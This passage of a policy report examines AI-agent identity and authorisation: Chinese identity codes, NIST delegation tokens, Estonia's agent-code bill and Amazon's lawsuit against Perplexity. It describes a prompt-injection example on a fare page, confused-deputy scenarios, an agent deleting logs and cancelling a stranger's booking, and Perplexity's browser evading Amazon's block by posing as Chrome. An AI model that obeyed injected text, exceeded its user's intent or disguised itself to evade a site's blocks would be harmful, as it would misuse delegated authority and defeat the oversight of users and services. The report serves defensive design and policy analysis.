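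The tests will also raise makers' costs for research, development and mass production, according to the 21st Century Business Herald, which Winzheng cites. Winzheng adds that Apple and Samsung would have to put the Chinese versions of their agents through separate checks. Testing would cost a small maker of smart glasses more per device than a large manufacturer, which can spread the cost over millions of phones.

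The ministry expects the benefits to outweigh this. An official told Xinhua that the notice would increase demand by making users trust the agents on their devices more. That is plausible for payments, where one widely reported theft could deter many people. It is less convincing for an assistant that sets alarms and translates menus. The published accounts do not describe a lighter procedure for such limited agents.

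### Who can look up a code

Officials can also use a record that helps Shambaugh find an attacker to track a critic. Chinese users register their phone numbers under their real names. If each copy of an assistant had its own code, and services logged that code, the authorities could connect searches, bookings and messages to one person, even if that person had a separate account with each app. A code shared by every copy of a product would itself reveal much less about any user, but it would also be less useful for finding an attacker.

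The ministry's explanation of GB/Z 185 does not cover who may look up the person behind a code, on what grounds, or how long anyone keeps the records. A trusted intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues suggested would protect users from curious companies. Its protection against the state would depend on whether it could refuse official requests, and a Chinese registration provider probably could not.

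Xiang recommends that agents process data on the phone where possible and that companies delete anything sent to the cloud after use. This would reduce the personal data that a company could lose or hand over. But it conflicts with keeping complete records, because an investigator can't reconstruct a wrong payment from deleted data. A log kept on the phone under the user's control could meet both aims, at least in disputes where the user has the log and wants to share it.

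### The app owner's right to refuse

Phone agents often work by reading the screen and tapping buttons as a person would, so an app's developer may never have agreed to their use. In March, the Science and Technology Daily reported that the launch of a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant had attracted wide attention. Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology told the newspaper that agent devices were bound to affect the existing app ecosystem, and that this was more than a clash of commercial interests.

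Developers have legitimate reasons to want a say in whether agents can use their apps. A bank may have designed its payment screen so that a human reads the warning, but an agent can tap through it. If an agent taps something by mistake, the app's owner may have to handle a refund request or a complaint. A developer that agrees to let agents in can also offer them a proper connection of the kind covered by Part 7 of GB/Z 185, which is more reliable than guessing which buttons to tap.

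This disadvantages users and rival companies. The airline can block the assistant even though the traveller has an account and has asked the assistant to use it. The owner of a very large app can exclude every outside agent and then offer its own. Tencent, for example, owns the chat app WeChat and also develops agents. A phone maker would have to accept whatever terms such an owner set, because an assistant that can't open the apps people use all day would be hard to sell. In the United States, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has raised a similar conflict between a user's permission and a platform's.

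The industry's own convention, published two days before the notice, may not help much. It leaves such access to negotiation, in which the companies with the most popular apps will have the most bargaining power.

A yes or no is also too crude for many apps. The airline might let agents search fares but want a human to confirm a non-refundable purchase. Separate declarations for each type of action would allow this, and would fit the Opinions' distinction between what an agent may do alone and what needs the user's authorisation. Regulators could also require app owners to apply the same conditions to all agents that pass the same security tests. An owner could still block agents from making payments on safety grounds, but only if it blocked its own agent too.

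## NIST and the technical means of proving whom an agent acts for

An airline could use a Chinese identity code to identify an agent, but not to check whether the traveller allowed the purchase. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the question of permission in 2026. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and writes technical standards and guidelines. It cannot fine a company or ban a product, so private firms are free to ignore its work on agents.

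Much of the technology NIST is considering is already in daily use. For example, people let a calendar app read their email without giving it their password. The app gets a limited permission that they can withdraw, and the same method could work for an agent that buys a plane ticket.

### What NIST has done so far

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, asked the public in January how to measure and improve the security of agents. Replies were due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises them. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others wanted agents to have unique identities, limited permissions and a way to cancel both at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing guidelines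 on digital identity are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

On 17 February, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative is meant to support standards written by industry, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST worries that adoption will be slow if people don't trust agents or if different companies' agents can't work together. Unlike the Chinese authorities, NIST leaves the protocols to industry and promises only voluntary guidelines.

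The most specific document is a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, including how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict every step it will take, how the agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how a log can link that action to the human who approved it. They also point out that an agent that reads several databases may combine them into an answer more sensitive than any single record, and someone has to determine whether the user may see it.

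The centre wants to produce a practice guide based on examples built in its laboratory. For now it is considering only agents inside organisations, such as those that manage staff calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Starting inside organisations is sensible because a company controls both its own agents and the systems they use. But this scope leaves out cases like those of the airline in the Lisbon example and Scott Shambaugh, which both involve a stranger's agent.

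The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a talk on NIST's next steps. The centre has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as a potential one and invited further comments.

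NIST also plans "overlays", versions of its general catalogue of security controls adapted to particular kinds of AI. Two will cover single agents and groups of agents, but the only outline NIST has released for comment covers predictive AI. Agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", a change that NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes to an executive order of 29 September. Older documents keep their original wording, so pages about the same project may use either "AI agents" or "SI agents", and a search may need both terms.

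### The claim that there was no federal guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agentic AI that it had written with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had said in July 2026 that there was "no known US government guidance specifically on agentic AI", but this was wrong by then.

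The claim seems to come from a much older document. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) quoted a very similar sentence from a Defense Department information centre. Friar and Payne (2025) wrote that sentence in June 2025 in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which answered an inquiry of a kind for which the centre allows four hours of research. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service updated its report in July 2026, which may have made the year-old sentence look current.

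The law firm Baker McKenzie finds that few US laws and court decisions explicitly refer to AI agents, and the May guidance is only advisory.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and the organisation should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it. This registry is internal to the organisation, unlike the national one proposed in Singapore's parliament.

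The agencies also want systems to check an agent's permission every time it acts. In their example, a system checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the old approval is still valid, so the attacker gets into customers' accounts and then into the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Why a borrowed password hides the agent

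Suppose the traveller gives the travel agency's assistant the password to an airline account. The assistant enters it on the login page, and the airline's server opens a session. Every later request carries the same session code the traveller's browser would send. The airline might suspect software if the clicks come very fast or from a data centre, but an agent can click more slowly, and one like OpenClaw can run on the traveller's own laptop.

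The airline's records will then show that the traveller bought the ticket for 5 December. If the traveller disputes this, neither side can easily prove who placed the order. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that shared passwords create such gaps in accountability, and that these gaps matter most in fields such as finance and health, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later.

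The password also gives the assistant far more access than it needs. The assistant could cancel another trip, spend loyalty points or change the email address on the account. The traveller has to change the password to withdraw this access.

An API key, which software often uses in place of a password, is not much safer. Whoever has the key can use it, it often gives access to a whole service, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on a person's computer under that person's user account creates a similar problem, because the computer can't distinguish the agent's commands from the person's.

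### A delegation credential, step by step

A delegation credential lets the traveller authorise the assistant without giving it a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes building such credentials on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give software limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who has logged in. The proposed design has one credential for the user, one for the agent and a third that records the user's delegation to the agent. NIST is considering the same two standards.

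In a simplified version, a single token from the airline does all the work:

1. The assistant asks the airline for permission to buy one return flight to Lisbon for under £200, and sends the traveller to the airline's own login page.
2. The traveller logs in there, so the assistant never sees the password.
3. The airline's authorisation server, the computer that grants access to accounts, displays the request, and the traveller approves it.
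4. The server writes the permission into a token, a short piece of data, signs it and sends it to the assistant.
5. The assistant sends the token to the booking system with its order.
6. The booking system checks the token and either sells the ticket or refuses.

The signature is a number that the server computes from the token's contents and a secret key. The booking system can check it with a matching public key. If the assistant, or a thief, changed £200 to £2,000, the check would fail.

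| Field in the token | Value | What the booking system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The airline's authorisation server | The signature matches this server's public key |
| User | Account 48213, the traveller | The booking is for this account |
| Agent | The travel agency's assistant | The order comes from this agent |
| Agent's key | A fingerprint of the assistant's public key | The assistant signed the order with the matching secret key |
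| Valid at | The airline's booking system | The token was meant for this system |
| Permitted action | Buy one return flight, London to Lisbon | The order is for this and nothing else |
| Spending limit | Under £200 | The full price, including fees, is below the limit |
| Time | Issued 14:00, expires 14:15 | The token has not expired |
| Token number | 9035 | Nobody has already bought a ticket with it |

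The booking system accepts an order for a £164 ticket at 14:06. It refuses a £212 ticket, a request to cancel another trip, and any order at 14:20. If the assistant misbehaves, the airline can block it without locking out the traveller.

Older OAuth permissions, such as "may manage bookings", are often too broad for this. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express details such as the route and the price. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, covers the row on the agent's key. It means that anyone who copied the token at 14:05 would also need the assistant's secret key to use it during the next ten minutes. A stolen API key with no expiry date works until someone notices the theft and revokes the key.

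The token in the table would not have prevented the wrong booking. It contains no travel date, so a ticket for 5 December passes every check. The airline could add a date field, but the assistant, which misread 12/5, would fill it in. The field would still help at step 3, because the airline's page would show the traveller "5 December" before any money moved. If the traveller approved it anyway, the token would at least be clear evidence of what they had approved, whereas the original request is ambiguous.

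The assistant could also exceed the spending limit by obtaining the same permission from two airlines. It could then spend almost £400, and each airline would see a valid purchase. Only someone who sees all the payments, such as the bank that issued the card, can enforce a limit on the whole trip. To enforce the rule of one ticket per token, the airline also has to keep a list of used token numbers, because the signature is still valid the second time.

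### When the agent hires a second agent

Suppose the assistant chooses the flight but leaves the payment to a payment agent run by another company. The assistant could pass on its token, but the airline would refuse the order after checking the agent's key. Without that check, the airline would mistake the payment agent for the assistant.

A better method is to exchange the token for a narrower one. The assistant sends its token to the airline's authorisation server and asks for a second token for the payment agent. The new token might contain:

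- **User:** the traveller, as before
- **Agent:** the payment agent, acting for the travel agency's assistant
- **Permitted action:** pay for reservation LX42
- **Spending limit:** £164
- **Expiry:** 14:10

The payment agent can't choose another flight or spend the remaining £36. Before issuing the token, the server checks that the assistant isn't requesting more than its own token allows. If the payment agent delegated to a third agent, the same check would apply, so permissions could never grow along the chain. The airline could later see from the tokens that the payment agent had paid, that the assistant had delegated the task to it, and that the traveller had started the process.

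CISA and its partners follow similar reasoning in their May guidance, advising that agents should not start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also recommends short-lived tokens that identify both the agent and the user, according to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*. Singapore's IMDA went further and advised that permissions should not pass between agents. Giving the payment agent a new, narrower token seems compatible with the purpose of that advice, since the agent never receives the assistant's own permission.

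The example is easy because one airline issues both tokens. If the assistant also hires a hotel's agent, the hotel has to decide whether to trust the airline's signature or ask the traveller to log in again. NIST lists several specifications for longer chains like this. One, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of the original permission from one system to the next, so that each can check that the permission has not been broadened. Another, WIMSE, covers how to identify software that works across several systems. These specifications are still being developed, and a company that adopts them now may have to change its systems later.

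### What a valid token leaves open

A valid token proves that the traveller allowed a certain kind of action, but not that the agent is acting sensibly or in the traveller's interest. Suppose a fare comparison page contains hidden text instructing agents to buy the £199 fare because the £164 one is no longer valid. If the assistant acts on this text, the order still passes every check in the table.

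The traveller loses £35, but the token still stops the attacker from using the assistant to empty the loyalty account or buy ten tickets. The best argument for narrow permissions is probably that they make misleading an agent much less profitable, even though they don't prevent it.

The same weakness can be very expensive when an agent has broad permissions. In one scenario in the May guidance, a purchasing agent has access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

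In another scenario, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. A delegation credential could help, because a log system that checked the employee's rights as well as the agent's would block the deletion. The credential would help less if the request came from an administrator who is allowed to delete logs and whose agent had read a malicious email.

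A token also doesn't help if the target service doesn't check it. The Australian gym's website, for example, let an agent cancel a stranger's reservation. A token limited to the user's own bookings would have stopped the cancellation only if the gym's software had compared the token with the reservation. A website that made that check would probably not have had the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to its warning that agents may carry out a task by means the user never intended. NIST also warns that an agent with tight permissions may still exploit a security flaw, or find a forgotten password and give itself more access.

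Approval screens bring back the problem of careless consent. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals who have stolen a password send login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It suggests that users could instead approve a plan for the whole task. For the flight, that might be one screen showing the route, date and price limit. The traveller would have only one screen to read, but every later step would depend on their having read it.

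Agents can also undermine the system by asking users directly for their passwords. The Model Context Protocol has a feature that lets software ask the user for more information during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user in a hurry may well type a password when a familiar assistant asks for it.

### How many agents identify themselves

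Few agents on the open web offer proof even of which agent they are, let alone whom they act for. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents. Most did not by default disclose to users or outsiders that they were AI. At least six used browser details and network addresses that make their traffic look human. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. Because the index relies mostly on public documentation, it may miss agents that identify themselves in ways their makers haven't documented.

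Even ChatGPT Agent's signature does not show which traveller sent a request or what that traveller allowed. The airline needs something like the token in the table to verify both.

Companies can require such tokens for their own agents, because they control the agents and the systems they use. Getting consumers to use them is much harder. NIST concedes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on secure logins, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. For now the password is easier, because the traveller already has it and the airline doesn't have to build anything.

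Agent operators also have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. A website that can recognise an agent can block it or charge it for access, while a disguised agent may be treated like any other customer. Operators are more likely to identify their agents if websites offer something in return, such as reliable access to bookings without tests designed to keep bots out.

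## Estonia's plan for a personal agent code

Estonia's government wants to let people mark an agent's actions as the agent's rather than their own. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an extra "agent code". A shared register would link the code to the person, so authorities could check whom an agent is acting for. Registration would be voluntary. The bill is still a draft and has no legal force unless Estonia's parliament passes it.

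According to the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the government wants services to be able to tell whether a person or that person's agent has acted, and agents' actions to be safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt.

### The identity system underneath

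Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file their records under it, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). The code is not secret. It appears on invoices and class lists, and knowing someone else's code does not give access to anything. To log in or sign a document, a person needs an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, along with PINs. Estonia has used this model for decades, according to Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*. Estonians now use their electronic IDs for nearly 500 million logins and more than 100 million legally binding signatures a year.

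The same system lets people act for one another. An accountant can file a company's taxes by logging in with their own identity and using rights the company has granted, without the owner's PIN. Ilves counted at least 191 permissions that a person can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each grant, or mandate, records who gives the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends.

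An agent can't receive a mandate because it has no code to enter in the record. The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number* points out that an agent usually logs in as its user instead and can access everything the user can.

### One agent and one tax return

Ilves described the design under discussion in August, in a personal essay that does not represent government policy. A person would request a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9. A separate register would tie it to its owner. Suppose a freelance translator in Tartu wants an agent to prepare a tax return. Under that design, the process might look like this:

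1. The translator logs in with an ID card and requests an agent code. The register records that the code belongs to the translator.
2. The translator grants the code a mandate to view income data and prepare this year's return, but not to file it. The mandate expires at the end of April.
3. The agent logs in to the tax portal under its own code and proves that it is entitled to use it.
4. The portal looks up the owner and the mandate, then opens the return for editing.
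5. The agent fills in the figures. If it tries to file the return, the portal refuses.
6. The translator logs in, corrects a deduction and signs with a PIN.

If the tax office later questions the return, its log will show which figures the agent entered and which one the translator changed. If the agent had used the translator's login, the log would attribute every entry to the translator.

Registering a code is only the first step. The second depends on a way to write mandates for agents, the third on secure keys, and the fourth on every service adapting its software. *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project in which the state's information authority, RIA, is working on part of this. The identity initiative covers how a person or business grants authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve covers how a public service verifies that authority, allows the right actions and records them.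 RIA is still preparing a market consultation for the project, so the code could exist well before many services can use it.

### From "digital identities" to one code per person

The original plan was broader. In June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory council's proposal to let AI act for people, companies and organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* said this would make Estonia the first country to create digital identities for AI agents. Users could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a set amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The government said this would let companies and individuals automate work without giving an agent access to all their data, as Desmarais (2026) reported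 in *Estonia creates AI ‘ID Codes’ to govern autonomous agents*.

Ilves says the plan grants agents no new rights and no legal personhood. Some readers took the announcement to mean that software would gain legal rights. Ilves cites a Bloomberg headline to that effect and a former minister's remark that Estonia was preparing "the world's first official non-human member of society". The government's phrase "digital identities for AI agents" probably encouraged the misunderstanding.

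Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry and former head of e-Residency, Estonia's digital ID programme for foreigners, now describes the plan differently. She says the codes would help people distinguish themselves from the machines acting in their name, rather than give agents identities of their own. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, sets out her case. People already use agents to analyse their emails, review bank balances and mobile phone plans, look for cheaper flights, buy the tickets and choose the seats. Users may give agents their credit card details to make these bookings, which Vahtras calls a security risk. She says such examples show why the state needs to regulate agents.

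The bank balance is a good example because an Estonian bank already files its records under personal codes and could give an agent read-only access. The flight is a weaker example because a foreign airline with no connection to the Estonian register would still ask for a card number, and the agent would still need one. A delegation credential from the airline or a spending limit at the bank would protect that traveller better.

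By late October, the government had narrowed the plan. Companies can't register agents at first, and each individual can register only one. The government wants to see how the system works before deciding on further steps.

A small pilot limited to individuals reduces the damage if something goes wrong, but it leaves out some of the most useful cases. In June, Michal listed compiling reports and preparing declarations among the future tasks for agents. Businesses do this work all year, while most individuals do it rarely. Such a pilot will reveal little about how a company with forty employees should control its bookkeeping agents.

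The limit of one agent may matter less than it seems. In the design Ilves describes, the code represents the person's machine identity rather than a particular program, so one code could serve many agents. Taavi Kotka, whom Ilves cites, argues for this approach because someone may use dozens of agents, in many versions, in a single day. But if officials interpret the limit literally, the translator would have to choose between an agent for taxes and one for email.

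### What the experts objected to

The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft. Delovye Vedomosti reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised it by 19 October, while other ministries stayed silent. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline.

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It warned that adopting the draft in that form could be dangerous and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. Agents would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If agents were less secure than that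 and users gave them broad authority, he warned, overall security could fall.

Vahtras replied that the codes don't give agents identities of their own. This addresses the fear of legal personhood but not Ansper's point, because a service still has to verify that the software using a code is entitled to use it, whether the code identifies the agent or its owner.

Ansper's warning also depends on what the mandate allows. With a moderately secure code, the translator's agent would be safer than with the translator's full login if it could only prepare one tax return, but less safe if it could sign anything. Estonia could therefore begin with mandates that only let agents view data and prepare documents, and wait for stronger keys before letting them pay or sign. The cabinet approved the bill about three weeks after the criticism appeared. This settled the disagreement within the government,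 but it does not show that anyone has solved the authentication problem.

### A register of people rather than programs

Software is hard to register because it is much harder to count than people. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on identifying agents, notes that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. If the translator switches to another company's agent, the agent code stays the same, whereas a register of software would need a new entry.

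The owner's identity is often the most useful information for a tax office or a bank. They can ask the translator about a suspicious payment, send the bill to the right address and check whether the translator had the right to see the data. They could do none of this with a register that listed only the program and its maker.

But the owner's name doesn't help much when the software is at fault. Suppose an update makes one popular assistant enter every deduction twice. The tax office would see errors from 3,000 agent codes, each tied to a different person, with nothing in the register to connect them. The office couldn't warn the assistant's other users or tell its maker which version had failed. The Chinese codes should make such faults easier to trace, since a company registers its agent with a provider that verifies it. The proposed American registry would also list the companies that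 provide agents.

Sharing one code among several agents causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the translator's email agent and tax agent both use it, the portal's log can't show which of them changed a figure. Cancelling the code would also stop both. An agent could solve this by sending both the owner's code and a signed identifier from the company that runs the software. The tax office could then contact the translator about the return and the company about the bug.

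### If someone steals the code

A thief who learned only the number should gain nothing, as with the personal code. But if a careless service accepted the number as proof of identity, anyone who had seen it on a form could act as the translator's agent, and the log would link those actions to the translator.

Stealing the means of authentication would be more serious. Using an ID card requires a PIN, so a thief needs both. An agent that works overnight can't wait for its owner to type a PIN, so its key would have to be available to the software at any time, perhaps on the translator's laptop or the agent operator's server. Malware could reach it there, much as some OpenClaw add-ons have leaked API keys, so it will be difficult to give an agent the level of security that Ansper wants. The PIN also ensures that a person takes part in every signature, and an agent that could sign alone would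 remove that check.

The thief could use the stolen key to do whatever the mandate allowed until somebody revoked it. Under the translator's narrow mandate, the thief could read income data and enter false figures but not file the return. A broad mandate to manage the translator's finances might let the thief empty an account. Prompt injection could cause the same damage without a stolen key.

A separate code makes recovery easier, because the translator could cancel it and keep using the ID card, the bank and the pharmacy. Cancellation would only work if services checked the register or the mandate at every login.

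### Agents that nobody registers

Because registration is voluntary, the code can achieve only part of the first aim. A valid code shows that an agent is acting, but a user who declines to register can still log in with an ID card and let an agent work in the open session. The portal will record the user, as it does now, so a missing code doesn't show that a person is acting.

Suppose agents carry out 200 of 1,000 sessions on the tax portal, and half of their users have registered. The portal will identify 100 sessions as automated. Agents will also carry out 100 of the other 900 sessions, about one in nine, but the portal won't be able to tell them apart from the rest.

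The people who register will probably be the careful ones. Someone who uses an agent for fraud has no reason to link it to their name, and an agent run from another country may have no Estonian owner. An Estonian register would have helped Scott Shambaugh identify the agent behind the article only if its owner had registered and the agent had attached the code to what it published. Even then, Shambaugh might have had to ask the authorities, since the plan describes a register that is open to them but not to the public.

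Making the code compulsory would not solve this by itself, because a service can't enforce the rule against agents it doesn't recognise. More people might register if registered agents got better access, such as a direct connection to the tax board's data. Estonia could try this more easily than most countries because the state runs many of the services that agents would use. An airline or a shop abroad would have to decide for itself whether to check an Estonian code.

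## The Amazon lawsuit against Perplexity and the draft US AI AGENT Act

A shop that can recognise an agent can also block it, even if one of the shop's customers sent it. Amazon wants to block the shopping agent of Perplexity, a San Francisco AI start-up, and sued the company in November 2025 under computer-fraud law. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. It lost the injunction on appeal in August, but the lawsuit continues.

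Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that would let registered agents use the largest online platforms on their users' behalf. The bill is before a Senate committee and has no legal force.

### How Perplexity's agent shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy printer paper, for example, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store, according to the appeals court's description in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). So part of the harness is on the customer's computer and part is on Perplexity's servers, which later became important in court.

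Every browser sends websites a short label naming the browser, called the user-agent string. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so the Assistant looked like a person shopping. Amazon also alleges in its complaint that other browsers with agents use distinct labels, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). But Amazon had also said that a distinct label would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had good reason to expect that it would lose access to the store if it identified its agent.

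The dispute began before Comet existed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, gives the company's side. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the Assistant in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

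When Amazon sued, it compared Perplexity's conduct to a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and argued that Amazon cared more about showing ads and upselling than about its customers (Semafor, *Perplexity cries 'bully' over Amazon's legal threats*, 2025).

### Why the customer's permission was not enough in March

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information that way, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A similar California law, the CDAFA, prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission.

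On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California found that Amazon would probably win its claims under both laws. According to PPC Land, she saw strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The appeals court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the platform. Similarly, a department store could ban a personal shopper who arrives with a customer's list and credit card.

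Amazon easily reached the $5,000 threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. These costs came from keeping the agent out rather than from repairing any damage it had done.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way. Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Chesney refused but delayed the order for seven days. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put the order on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so it never took effect.

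### Why the appeals court disagreed

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The panel did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission. It asked who had accessed Amazon's computers in the first place. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

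1. To "access" a computer means to enter it, as the Supreme Court held in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person. The Assistant is currently a tool.
3. The customer therefore enters Amazon's computers, with the tool's help.
4. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but neither amounts to entering Amazon's servers.
5. If the law is ambiguous, courts must read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also make criminals of customers, for helping Perplexity to get in.

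The panel reached the same result under the California law, although that law defines access more broadly. It also found little evidence of lasting harm to Amazon, reasoning that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it if it shopped badly.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position on access, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct (EFF). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had already called the March ruling a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. He wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that the panel seemed to agree.

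Under the panel's approach, much depends on where the software runs. The assistant that booked the flight to Lisbon runs on a software firm's servers. If it logged in to the airline's site with the traveller's password, the firm's computers would be accessing the airline's, and the firm would find it harder to argue that only the traveller had done so. An OpenClaw agent on the traveller's laptop would be closer to Comet. Most customers would never notice this difference, and it has little to do with how much risk the agent creates for the airline.

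Treating the agent as a tool also works better when it buys printer paper than in the Australian gym case, where an agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. The user may never have requested the cancellation, so if only the user can "access" a website, it is unclear who intentionally accessed the gym's system. The panel did not have to deal with such a case.

### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid, apparently this request, and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

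The case then went back to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint, reported on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from the store.

The new allegations could matter because the panel limited its ruling to the facts it had, as Retail Insight Network noted. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers play a larger part in entering accounts than the panel believed, the reasoning on access might no longer apply.

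The panel also did not give customers a right to send agents. It interpreted two computer-fraud laws, so the ruling leaves open whether Perplexity or its users broke Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon can also keep trying to block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse. Operators that disguise their agents can keep trying to get around the blocks, with less fear of a computer-fraud claim than before.

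### What Warner's bill would change

Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Accounts from August or later that still call it only a discussion draft are out of date. The bill is part of a package of AI legislation that Warner announced in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). (The package includes a SAFE AI Act on sexual abuse imagery, which is separate from the draft SAFE AI Act on AI developers' liability.)

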